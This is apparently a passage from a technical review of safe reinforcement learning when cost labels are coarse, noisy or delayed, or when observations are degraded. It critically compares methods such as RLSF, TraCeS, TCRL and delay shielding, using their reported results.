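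They assume that old information fades. If two agents start with different beliefs about where they are, and then take the same action and make the same observation, the distance between their beliefs must shrink by a factor of at least $1-\kappa$, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the unsafe share above). The window model's prediction of a policy's total cost then differs from the true expected cost by at most

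$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. The same bound holds for the reward. A policy that meets the tightened budget $d-\delta(l)$ in the window model is therefore certain to meet the real budget $d$. Bounds on a robot's real cost from its simulated cost use the same device of a safety margin for the model's error.

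The margin can be impractically large. The experiments use $\gamma=0.9$, so $\delta(l)=200(1-\kappa)^l$, and a cost limit of about 0.692. If $\kappa$ were 0.5, a window of eight actions would have an error bound of 0.78, more than the cost limit itself. A window of nine actions would lower the bound to 0.39, but with the experiment's five possible observations and four actions, there are about 2.6 trillion windows of that length, and the method stores a separate entry for each.

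The test world is a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and several unsafe cells. The agent's moves sometimes go astray, and instead of its position it receives one of five signals, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", which is occasionally wrong. Zaccaria and colleagues computed reference policies from a complete description of the grid:

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, with the cost limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
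| Full observation, with the cost limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |

Hiding the state reduces the achievable reward by about 18 per cent at the same level of safety. The reward figure for the hidden-state case comes from an approximate solver, so the real loss may be slightly smaller.

The learned policies exceeded the cost limit. The main runs did not tighten the budget, because computing the margin requires $\kappa$, which was treated as unknown in the experiments. With a window of four actions, the policies from 10,000 rounds of training had an average cost 0.237 above the limit, about a third too high. With no memory of earlier steps, the excess was 0.682, so the cost was nearly double the limit. In another test, with a window of three actions, tighter budgets reduced both the true cost and the reward.

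All of these results use exact costs. In the formal model, the agent can't see its true state but receives the exact cost of that state and its action at every step. The sampling version of the algorithm learns from those costs, and the main experiments calculate policy costs directly from the known model. The theorem therefore covers a robot that doesn't know exactly where it is but always learns whether it has just entered a forbidden zone, a signal few deployed robots have.

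The two problems can be handled together in the simplest case. If a labeler recorded 60 per cent of the cost everywhere and raised no false alarms, the learner could apply a limit of $0.6\,(d-\delta(l))$ to the recorded cost. With a window of nine actions and $\kappa=0.5$, the limit would be about 0.18 instead of 0.692. If the detection rate varied between cells, the designer would have to use the lowest rate that any policy could exploit, and a rate of zero in a single cell would leave no usable limit.

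## Experiments that withhold or corrupt the cost labels

In the theorem on hidden state, the learner still receives the exact cost of every step. Several groups have trained agents without that information. In most of their experiments, the simulator computes the ground-truth cost, a script reduces it to a coarser signal, such as one label per episode, and the learner receives only that signal. After training, the researchers score the policy with the ground-truth cost to measure how unsafe it is.

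### One label for many steps

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). An evaluator watches an episode split into fixed-length segments and marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The learner is given the budget but has to infer the cost function, which assigns each state-action pair a cost of 0 or 1.

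The learner must work out which steps in an unsafe segment earned the label. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe, a segment of $k$ steps is safe with probability $\prod_t p_t$. Standard training would maximise the logarithm of $1-\prod_t p_t$ for each unsafe segment, but over long segments the product collapses. With $p_t=0.98$ and 500 steps it is about 0.00004, and the training updates become unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore replace $1-\prod_t p_t$ with $\prod_t(1-p_t)$, which gives the loss

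$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\ \sum_t \log p_t\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\ \sum_t \log(1-p_t)$$

This amounts to giving every step the label of its segment and training an ordinary classifier. If a state-action pair $x$ occurs $g(x)$ times in safe segments and $b(x)$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its safety is

$$p^*(x)=\frac{g(x)}{g(x)+b(x)}$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when this value is below one half, meaning that $x$ occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

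The rule biases the inferred cost upward. An unsafe step always gets a cost of 1 because it never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, but a safe step can also get a cost of 1 because it shares segments with unsafe steps. Suppose that every episode starts at the same spot, each episode has a single label, and 60 per cent of episodes go wrong later on. The starting spot then gets a cost of 1 although it is safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the budget on the inferred cost is also within it on the true cost. The bias makes the learner too cautious, and it is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step. The proof requires correct labels and data on every state. A missed violation puts an unsafe step into a segment labelled safe, and the inferred cost can then be too low.

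The experiments compare RLSF with PPO plus a Lagrangian penalty trained on exact costs. Six of the eleven tasks show the pattern:

| Task | One label covers | Exact costs: reward; violations | RLSF: reward; violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Whole episode | 45.3; 0.40% of steps | 36.4; 1.90% of steps |
| Car Circle | Whole episode | 14.3; 0.84% | 9.4; 0.54% |
| HalfCheetah | Whole episode | 2,787; 0.42% | 2,113; 0.06% |
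| Walker2d | Whole episode | 2,947; 0.16% | 2,783; 0.05% |
| Point Goal | One step | 26.2; cost 34.2 (budget 40) | 24.7; cost 35.1 |
| Car Push | One step | 3.1; cost 20.5 (budget 35) | 1.5; cost 27.7 |

The comparison disadvantages RLSF by setting the mean of its six runs against the best run with exact costs. However, it favours RLSF in the Goal and Push tasks, the most difficult of the set, because the evaluator judged every step of the episodes it saw. Those rows test whether a learner can manage with fewer labelled episodes, and provide little evidence about the effect of losing the per-step cost. In the four rows with one label per episode, RLSF earned between 6 and 35 per cent less reward and had a higher violation rate only in Point Circle, which is a fairly good result given how much information it lost.

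Whole-episode labels are much less useful without a step that identifies which parts of an episode were unsafe. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, train a policy to copy good episodes and avoid bad ones. They prove that if the violating episodes can be identified, an ideal policy that avoids all of them meets the constraint, even when the cost function is unknown. Learning such a policy is harder. When Chirra and colleagues ran this method with feedback on every episode, the policy committed violations in 35 per cent of steps in Point Circle, and in HalfCheetah it was safe but earned a reward of only 257.

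A cost function inferred with one robot can also be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function with the simple Point robot and used it to train a different robot, Doggo, on the Goal task. Doggo ended with a true cost of 37.3 against a budget of 40, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the exact cost. This result, from three seeds, modestly supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that separate safety rules are easier to reuse.

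### One stop label per episode

Many operators have only old logs in which a supervisor or a safety system stopped the machine. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes like these, without new trials or further labels. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, assume that each unsafe episode ends at its first violation and carries one label there. An episode's total cost $C$ is therefore 1 or 0, so a budget on the average cost limits the share of episodes that end in a violation, however many unsafe steps would have followed.

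A learner that used these labels directly would see a cost only at the moment of failure. The method, RCI (Redistribution-based Cost Inference), first trains a sequence model to predict the episode's total cost from its opening steps. If $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the cost assigned to that step is

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t$$

with $\hat C_{-1}=0$. The correction $\delta_t$ is zero except at the last step $T$, where it equals $C-\hat C_T$. In a four-step unsafe episode with predictions of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the assigned costs are 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4. The third step gets the largest share because that is where failure became likely, and the four costs add up to 1, as the label requires.

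Gelo and colleagues prove that, because the totals always match, redistribution does not change which policies are within the budget or which of those is best. This holds even if the sequence model predicts badly. However, the totals match the labels, which may be wrong. If the supervisor missed a collision, the assigned costs for that episode add up to zero, so redistribution preserves the error.

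Gelo and colleagues generated 5,000 episodes in each of two simulators, one of highway traffic and one of a robot arm reaching for a target near a forbidden sphere. They recorded policies that had learned the tasks without regard to safety, and one highway dataset also included random driving. A program removed everything after the first unsafe step in an episode, such as a car coming within 0.2 units of another. The comparison methods used the same constrained learning algorithm with either the raw stop labels or a classifier's danger estimates.

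RCI reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two simulators. On the highway, a test found no significant loss of reward compared with a learner that ignored safety ($p=0.35$), although with so few runs it may have missed a moderate loss. The method of choosing a policy also helped. For each learning method, Gelo and colleagues tried five budgets with three policies at each, took the policy with the fewest violations and scored it against the ground truth on 1,000 new episodes. An operator would already need a trustworthy count of violations to choose a policy this way.

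### Labels that are wrong

Gelo and colleagues then corrupted the highway labels in two ways. They either moved each stop point up to 15 steps earlier or later, or flipped the labels of a random 20 per cent of episodes, so that unsafe episodes lost their stop label and safe ones gained one at a random time. Rewards stayed stable, and RCI's violation rate changed less than those of the two comparison methods. RCI probably tolerates shifted stop points because it spreads the cost over earlier steps anyway.

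These runs kept the safety budget chosen under clean labels and were again scored against the ground truth. This isolates the effect of bad labels on training, which was the aim, but an operator with bad labels would also have to use them to set the budget and judge the result. Flipping 20 per cent of labels gives a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent. By the misclassification formula, a policy that violates in 10 per cent of episodes would have a recorded rate of 26 per cent, and one that violates in 2 per cent would have a recorded rate of 21.2 per cent, so a fivefold reduction in violations would appear as a reduction of less than a fifth. A policy that never violates would still have a recorded rate of 20 per cent and would fail any budget below that.

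*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) withholds both the cost function and the budget from the learner. A labeler says only whether an episode is still acceptable at certain checkpoints, and an episode that becomes unacceptable stays so. The method gives each step a factor $r_t$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to predict the probability that the episode is still acceptable. A low factor marks a step that probably contributed to the rejection. The step's cost is $-\log r_t$. If a policy keeps the expected total cost of an episode below $-\log 0.9\approx0.105$, the predicted acceptance rate is at least 90 per cent.

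With correct labels, TraCeS kept the average true cost within the hidden budget of 25 on all twelve tasks. PPO with a Lagrangian penalty and exact costs exceeded the budget on five of them, so exact costs were no guarantee of a safe policy, but it earned more reward on eleven. In a separate test, Low and colleagues flipped labels at random and allowed 1,000 labelled episodes per run. The average true costs were:

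| Task | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the tasks, but in Hopper costs were a third over budget with only 5 per cent of labels wrong. Training also became unreliable, which the averages don't show. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the standard deviation across seeds was 55 in Hopper and 36 in CarRun, compared with under 5 in both without flips, so some policies must have been far over budget. Where costs stayed low, it was partly because the policies were more cautious. In AntRun, for example, reward fell from 494 to 310.

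The flips were probably also easier to correct than real mistakes. Ant and Hopper had a checkpoint every 20 steps, up to 50 in a full episode. After an accident halfway through, about 25 checkpoints should be marked unacceptable. If the flips are independent and the flip rate is 20 per cent, about 20 of those labels would still be correct, but a person who misses the accident would probably mislabel all 25.

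### Clip comparisons and 200 yes-or-no answers

People often find it easier to say which of two clips looks safer than to give either one a number. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use such comparisons to choose training data. From 1,000 pairs of short clips, they train a model that gives each state a safety value, so that the clip with the higher total is more likely to be the safer one. They then keep the recorded episodes with the highest average safety values and train a policy to copy the actions in them (behaviour cloning).

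The procedure checks the selection against a second, smaller set of labels. The labeler records whether the total cost of each of 200 episodes, drawn at random from the whole dataset, exceeded the budget. The procedure starts with the top 15 per cent of episodes by score, which will contain about 30 of the 200. It counts the over-budget episodes among those 30 and tests whether so low a count would be likely if more than a quarter of the selection were over budget. In a large dataset, the selection passes if at most about 4 of the 30 are over budget. The procedure then tries larger selections and stops at the first failure. If the first selection fails, it falls back on a cautious selection, which it reports as uncertified.

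The procedure has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25 per cent unsafe. This is a weaker guarantee than 90 per cent confidence in any certificate issued. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw 2,000 times per setting on the Ant task, the procedure certified a selection in under 1 per cent of draws, and each of those certificates was wrong. They recommend reading a certificate together with the estimated probability of getting one.

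The certificate also covers only the training data. The final policies were within budget on twelve of fifteen tasks, but only four of those twelve had a certificate. In Swimmer, 14.5 per cent of the selected episodes were over budget, below the limit of 25 per cent, yet the policy trained on them had a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Copying also introduces errors, since even policies trained only on episodes that were truly within budget failed on three of twenty tasks.

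Staying within budget on twelve of fifteen tasks is a strong result for so little supervision. Copying only the truly safe episodes, which requires a correct label on every episode, also stayed within budget on twelve. But some of the safety came from accomplishing less. In PointButton1, the selected data led to a reward of −0.10, while copying the entire dataset earned 7.45. The comparisons also made little difference, since a classifier trained on the 200 yes-or-no answers alone stayed within budget on eleven tasks.

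Haroon and Fleming also tried noisy labels and a labeler that sometimes picks the wrong clip. The selections became less pure, but no false certificates appeared. The proof nevertheless depends on the 200 answers being correct. If a labeler missed half of the over-budget episodes and raised no false alarms, a limit of 25 per cent unsafe episodes would become a limit of 50 per cent without any sign of the change in the certificate.

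### When exact costs did not help

Haroon and Fleming found that a learner kept costs lower with clip comparisons than with the exact cost of every step, the opposite of what one would expect. They used advantage-weighted regression, a standard alternative to selecting whole episodes, which copies every recorded action but gives more weight to actions that lead to better-looking states. They ran it once with the values learned from comparisons and once with exact per-step costs in their place. With exact costs, the policies had costs of 235 in HalfCheetah and 169 in Ant, against a budget of 20. With the learned values, the cost was close to zero in both, but the reward in HalfCheetah fell to 544, about a fifth of the reward from copying everything.

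The learned values decline as a violation approaches, whereas an exact per-step cost stays at zero until the violation occurs. This difference can't fully explain the results, because Haroon and Fleming also tried the exact sum of future costs, which does reflect upcoming violations, and it did even worse (297 and 251). They argue that reweighting single steps breaks up manoeuvres that are safe only as a whole.

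They prove this for an artificial corridor where the agent picks a safe or a risky action at each step. In one simulated version, an expert who always picks the safe action produced 20 per cent of the recorded episodes, and a sloppy driver who picks it 70 per cent of the time produced the rest. The safe action therefore makes up 76 per cent of the records at every step. A policy that copies these proportions gets through ten steps without a violation only about 6 per cent of the time ($0.76^{10}$), although more than 20 per cent of the recorded episodes did. Weighting safe actions 20 times as heavily raises the proportion to 98.4 per cent, but a violation is still almost certain over 1,000 steps. Copying only the episodes without any violation gives a policy that always picks the safe action.

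This is good evidence that exact costs are not sufficient, but it does not show that they are useless, because the failure is specific to one way of using them. That method met the budget in PointGoal1 after Haroon and Fleming sharpened the weights, though not in two other navigation tasks. At their standard settings, three established offline algorithms that use the cost of every step were within budget on only five, four and two of the fifteen tasks. The best of them, CDT, became safe on all four certified tasks when it trained on the certified selections instead of the full data. A benchmark that ranks algorithms under exact costs may therefore mainly measure how well each one uses its data, and that ranking may not hold for learners with weaker labels.

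### Rankings and rare, large costs

Comparisons show which episode is worse but not by how much, which matters when costs must stay within a budget. If nine episodes have a cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 200, the average is 29, which is over a budget of 25. A model that ranked the episodes correctly but gave the worst one a cost of 40 would put the average at 13, within the budget. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) argues that the standard Bradley-Terry model of comparisons tends to make this error. True costs often have a long tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to incur further costs, while the inferred costs are more symmetric.

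Their labels include a safe-or-unsafe mark for each episode as well as the comparisons. Standard training pushes the inferred cost of an unsafe episode above the threshold, which they set at zero. Li and colleagues push it above a higher value $\delta$, leaving a "dead zone" between the two, and this stretches the upper tail. On three navigation tasks, the true costs and rewards were:

| Task (budget) | Exact costs | Dead zone | Standard comparisons | RLSF |
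|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7; reward 23.5 | 18.5; 23.4 | 27.0; 24.3 | 8.2; 5.8 |
| Push (35) | 36.2; reward 4.8 | 34.9; 3.2 | 41.9; 4.1 | 20.1; 1.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3; reward 9.0 | 37.5; 8.7 | 50.8; 9.0 | 4.3; −2.0 |

Learning from standard comparisons underestimates the cost and produces policies that exceed the budget, while RLSF overestimates the cost and its policies earn little reward. The direction of the error depends on the model that interprets the labels, even when the labels are correct. RLSF's reward of 5.8 on Goal is also far below the 24.7 that Chirra and colleagues reported on their Point Goal task with one label per step. Li and colleagues attribute RLSF's caution to learning from segments. The set-ups differ, but the contrast suggests that the earlier success depended on per-step labels.

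The dead zone needs tuning. In tests on Goal and Push, a value of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small to fix the problem and 2 made the policy too cautious. Li and colleagues could see this because they had the true costs. During training, their method also adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. If the labeler misses 40 per cent of unsafe episodes, the method will match the wrong share. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume feedback without noise or inconsistency.

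Li and colleagues ran a preliminary test on language models, where there was no simulator state to provide a score, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their method had a win rate of 82.1 per cent for harmlessness, compared with 76.5 per cent for a standard method. Without knowing the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, we can't tell whether a difference of this size is real or comes from the judge's errors.

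### Labels that arrive late or go missing in one place

A label at the end of an episode may come hundreds of steps after the violation. Low and colleagues tested the effect of such delays by spacing out their checkpoints. When the interval grew from 20 steps to 100, the true cost rose above the budget of 25 in Hopper (from 18.0 to 26.3) and Walker2d (from 22.6 to 28.0), but fell slightly in Ant. With a single label at the end of each episode and five times as many labelled episodes, Ant and CarRun stayed within budget, AntRun was slightly over at 26.6, and HalfCheetah was at 50.8.

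These experiments make it harder to locate the violation, but the learner still receives the label before using the episode. The stop points that Gelo and colleagues moved by 15 steps also gave the wrong time for the violation but reached the learner without delay. With a true reporting delay, the policy may have changed many times before anyone learns of the violation.

Experiments in which the cost label arrives late are hard to find, and there may be none. Research on delays in control mostly concerns measurements that arrive late or actions that take effect late. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) surveys systems with these delays, which can make a vehicle overshoot and get too close to the one ahead, for example. A cost can count these overshoots, and a limit on total cost suits them because the effects build up over time.

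The experiments above also don't make violations harder to detect in some places than in others. The monitored worlds of Parisi and colleagues come closest, but they have no separate cost or budget. A test would be easy to build because the simulator already records every violation. A researcher could delay each label by 50 policy updates, or delete 90 per cent of the violation labels on one side of the room, and then score the policy using the complete record.

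### Labelers made from the cost function

Nearly all the labels in these experiments come from the benchmark's own cost function. Chirra and colleagues simulated the evaluator with a script and say that studies with people would be valuable. Haroon and Fleming defend using a perfect labeler because it lets them study the algorithm without labeler errors affecting the results. That is a sound reason for a first experiment, since better human labels cannot fix a method that fails with perfect coarse ones. Success shows only that a method can learn without per-step detail, not how well it would handle a labeler's mistakes.

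Random flips are milder than those mistakes. If RLSF receives one label per step and 20 per cent of labels are flipped at random, an unsafe state is marked unsafe 80 per cent of the time and a safe state is marked unsafe 20 per cent of the time. RLSF uses the more common label for each state, so with enough data it classifies both correctly. If a camera instead detects only 10 per cent of the violations behind a shelf, the unsafe states there are marked safe 90 per cent of the time. RLSF then gives them a cost of 0, however much data it collects. The inferred cost was supposed to be at least as high as the true cost, but for these states it is too low.

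Some of the simulated questions would also be hard for a person to answer. In TraCeS and Certified Safety Curation, a label depends on whether the total cost has passed a budget. In a 1,000-step episode with a budget of 25, the labeler would have to distinguish 25 unsafe steps from 26. The script counts them exactly, but a person watching a video would probably react to the worst moment and lose count of the rest. People's errors would then cluster near the budget, where a learner that maximises reward also tends to end up.

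Only one of the experiments with simulated robots used human safety labels, and it was very small. Low and colleagues had a person watch HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and mark whether it fell within 150 steps. They switched off the task reward so that the policy had nothing to gain from an unsafe action. After 100 labelled episodes in each of three runs, the annotator watched 10 new episodes per run without knowing which method had produced them. TraCeS avoided a fall in 20 of 30 episodes and RLSF in 15, a difference that could easily be chance. The score came from the annotator's judgement rather than the simulator's state, so the number of falls the annotator missed is unknown. Falls are also among the easiest violations to see, and many of the violations that matter in a warehouse or on a road are much easier to overlook.

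## Experiments that limit what the policy observes while costs stay exact

Other researchers degrade the policy's input but leave the cost signal intact. They replace positions and distances with camera images, or they delay the readings or add errors to them. The simulator still computes the exact cost from the true positions, and the learner usually trains on that cost.

These experiments test how well a policy acts on poor information, but not how well safety can be learned or judged from it. Suppose fog hides a hazard from a robot's camera and the robot drives into it. In the simulator, the learner still receives a cost of 1, so it can learn to slow the robot down in foggy corners. On a real floor, the same fog might also hide the accident from the camera that records violations. The learner would then receive a cost of 0 and no signal to change the robot's behavior.

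### Learning from camera images

By default, CRAX gives the policy distance readings and the robot's joint positions and speeds. It can replace these with 64-by-64-pixel colour images from either a camera on the robot or an external camera. Tomilin and colleagues compared all three inputs under the usual budget of 25, using PPO, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, FOCOPS, and P3O, which raises its penalty when costs exceed the budget.

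On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images. PPO also failed, even though it ignores costs, so the failures reflect the difficulty of learning from images and provide little evidence about safety. On the other three tasks (Goal, Push and Circle), every method earned less reward with the onboard camera than with the default readings, and less still with the outside camera. Costs were also harder to keep within the budget, particularly with the outside camera, and scores varied more between runs. The constrained methods therefore gave up reward without becoming reliably safe, even though they trained on exact costs.

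An earlier benchmark uses images as the only input. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, built six tasks on the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent has a first-person view of 160 by 120 pixels. In Armament Burden, it collects weapons and pays a cost for carrying more than its capacity. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets and pays for harming bystanders. The results that the paper marks as safe are consistent with budgets of 50 and 5 for these tasks. Each cell below gives the reward, then the cost:

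| Method | Armament Burden, easiest | Armament Burden, hardest | Collateral Damage, easiest | Collateral Damage, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 9.68; 109.3 | 1.99; 118.2 | 78.6; 41.1 | 34.9; 84.4 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 5.47; 3.7 | 0.04; 0.05 | 68.7; 24.0 | 3.9; 1.4 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 7.51; 52.4 | 2.03; 31.9 | 29.1; 5.6 | 12.2; 5.3 |
| PPOPID | 8.99; 49.8 | 2.78; 33.9 | 43.3; 5.03 | 14.5; 4.97 |
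| P3O | 8.60; 40.7 | 2.61; 29.9 | 46.5; 5.97 | 13.6; 4.1 |

PPOPID adjusts the penalty weight according to the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In three of the four columns, its cost ended within 1 per cent of the budget, even though the policy works from small, partial images. The penalty weight depends on the exact count, not the images, so a cost signal that missed some of the harm would let the true cost settle above the budget.

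Because the penalty holds costs near the budget, better vision mostly raises the reward. In one test, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy used the simulator's own labels to paint each type of object in a fixed colour. PPOPID then earned 21 per cent more reward in the middle level of Armament Burden, at a similar cost. In the grid world of Zaccaria and colleagues, too, poorer information reduced the reward at a similar level of safety. Adding depth information raised the reward by 34 per cent in a task that involves climbing down into a cave, but that test used plain PPO, which ignores the cost of falling.

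### Observations chosen to cause violations

An attacker can choose the observation errors that do the most damage, whereas blur adds errors that aren't aimed at any particular failure. Liu, Guo and colleagues showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) that many policies with the highest reward within their cost budget become unsafe under such attacks. They proposed one attack that maximises cost and another that maximises reward. The reward attack works because the most rewarding behaviour is often unsafe. An operator who watches only the task reward would notice nothing wrong.

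Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study errors that build up over time, such as a positioning error that grows until a warehouse robot drives into a forbidden area. Their attack budget $\epsilon$, which is separate from the cost budget, limits how far the observed state can be from the true one. A second limit restricts how much the error can change from one step to the next. This limit loosens as the attack continues, so the error can drift further without sudden jumps.

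The defence estimates the cost that would follow if every later observation were as harmful as the attack budget allows. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the estimate satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Omega(s')$ contains every action the policy might take if its observation were anywhere within $\epsilon$ of $s'$. Suppose a robot brakes whenever a hazard appears to be less than 50 cm away. The true distance is 45 cm, and the observation can be wrong by 10 cm. An ordinary estimate assumes that the robot brakes, for a future cost of 0. But the hazard could appear to be 55 cm away, so $\Omega$ also contains driving on, with a future cost of 12, say. The worst-case estimate is therefore 12.

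During training, the method keeps this estimate below the cost budget. It also limits how strongly rewards correlate over time, to make the reward function harder for an attacker to learn. The printed formula for the training target has a minimum where this definition has a maximum. The minimum is presumably an error carried over from work on worst-case rewards, since it would estimate the best case for costs.

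Xu and colleagues tested four simulated tasks with ten seeds each. The table gives the true cost per episode under their drifting attack and under an attack that simply maximises cost at each step:

| Task | No defence, no attack | No defence, drifting attack | TCRL, drifting attack | TCRL, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 7.78 | 75.44 | 3.84 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | 4.55 | 241.54 | 1.56 | 6.62 |
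| Car-Circle | 0.18 | 2.72 | 2.38 | 7.58 |
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 30.78 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

TCRL greatly reduced costs in three tasks but barely reduced them in Car-Circle. When Xu and colleagues removed the worst-case cost estimate, costs under the drifting attack rose to between 4.75 and 27.6, so the estimate seems to provide most of the protection.

The drifting attack is probably not the worst case, though the paper calls it that. The maximum-cost attack did more damage to TCRL on every task, and a policy trained against that attack had lower costs under it than TCRL did. The drifting attack should also reduce the reward, yet on all four tasks TCRL earned more reward under it than without an attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to TCRL's cautious strategy, which sacrifices reward in normal conditions but helps under attack. A simpler explanation is that the attack was poorly suited to this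 policy.

The defence also requires information that only a simulator reliably provides. Training uses the exact cost and the true state at the centre of each region of possible observations, and the designer has to choose $\epsilon$ in advance. The attacks never alter the cost signal, but on a real floor, a false position could corrupt both the robot's steering and any violation log that relies on the same positioning system.

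Even an exact total cost can be misleading if attacks end episodes early. A robot that commits a violation in 2 per cent of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 20. If an attack raises the rate to 15 per cent and the robot crashes after 100 steps, the total is only 15. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the violation rate per step and the share of episodes that end early alongside the total.

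### Privileged information during training

Designers can use the simulator's full state to train a robot that will have only a camera when deployed. State that the deployed policy cannot observe is called privileged information. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged information that includes the robot's velocity and the positions of the hazards and the goal. It combines this information with a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The policy trains on 15-step sequences that the network generates.

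| Component | Information used in training | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Summary of the camera images and past actions | Kept |
| Camera world model | Images, plus a training target that includes the true state | Kept, using images only |
| Privileged world model | True state | Removed |
| Reward and cost predictors | Images and true state | Removed |
| Critics, which estimate future reward and cost | Images and true state | Removed |

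During training, a separate part of the camera model's network summarises the images together with the true state, and the summary based on images alone is pulled towards this fuller summary. This teaches the policy to infer some of the hidden information from the images.

The main argument for privileged critics is that better cost estimates should produce a safer policy. Suppose a hazard is behind a corner half the time, and driving on incurs a cost of 20 if the hazard is there and 0 if it isn't. A critic that receives only the image has to learn the average of 10 from results that are either 0 or 20. A critic that also receives the hazard's position can learn the two cases separately, so its estimates show the policy more clearly which actions caused the cost.

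Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that agents without privileged information underestimate future costs. They prove that the best achievable reward is at least as high when calculated from the true state as from the agent's observations, and they apply the same inequality to costs. This step is doubtful because the proof assumes that the agent picks the highest-value actions, and a safe agent does not try to maximise its cost. In the example above, the average for a fixed policy is 10 whether or not the critic knows where the hazard is.

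The experiments support a gain in reward more clearly than a gain in safety. On three tasks from Guard, another safety benchmark, adding privileged information raised the average reward from 4.52 to 10.68, but the average cost also rose, from 4.24 to 4.59. Training with privileged information took 28 per cent longer. On Safety-Gymnasium, Huang and colleagues report costs near zero, but their detailed results conflict. With a cost limit of 2, costs on four tasks range from 0.93 to 2.01 in one set of results and from 0.4 to 12.5 in another, where three of the four exceed the limit.

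Without the alignment step, but with the privileged critics kept, the method was only marginally better than one with no privileged information. The benefit therefore seems to come more from better use of the images than from better cost estimates. Privileged information can also make results worse. In another method, a teacher policy with access to the full state trained a student that had only images. On Guard, the student had an average reward of 1.08 and a cost of 11.87, a lower reward and higher cost than training without privileged information, probably because it could not observe the information the teacher was using.

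Nothing in this design measures the robot's costs after deployment. The cost predictor and the critic are gone, and both relied on privileged inputs that the camera can't supply. If a new floor surface makes the robot slide into hazards, the policy won't adjust and the violations won't be counted. An operator could install extra sensors at a few sites to recover some of the missing state, but those sensors would have their own detection and false-alarm rates.

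### Late observations and late actions

A policy can also receive accurate information too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres during a half-second delay, so a policy that treats the last image as current will brake 10 metres too late. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains that only the total delay from observing, computing and acting matters for decision-making.

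The standard remedy, which *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) describes, is to give the policy the last observed state together with every action since. With a delay of $\Delta$ steps, the input is

$$x_t=(s_{t-\Delta},\,a_{t-\Delta},\,\ldots,\,a_{t-1})$$

From this, the policy can work out the probability of each possible current state, and ordinary learning algorithms apply again. But the input becomes unwieldy as the delay grows. With three possible actions, there are 27 action sequences for a delay of three steps and 59,049 for a delay of ten.

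This remedy helps the policy choose good actions but doesn't guarantee that those actions are safe. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, add a shield, a program that replaces any action that could lead to a violation. They compute the shield by solving a game in which the other road users always make the most dangerous move. The shield permits an action only if the car can still avoid a violation from every state it might currently be in.

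Tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, combined shields with a deliberately reckless driver and delays of up to three half-second steps. In one scenario, another car approached the same intersection, and in the other, pedestrians were near a crosswalk. Longer delays made the shield brake earlier and intervene for longer. It often switched on and off because the worst case it had prepared for did not happen. The car had no collisions in either scenario. In the pedestrian tests, rounding errors in the model occasionally left the shield with no provably safe action, but no violation followed.

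A shield doesn't need a cost signal because it uses a safety rule and a model of how everything moves. Its guarantee holds only if the model covers what other road users can do and the real delay never exceeds the assumed maximum, even during a network fault.

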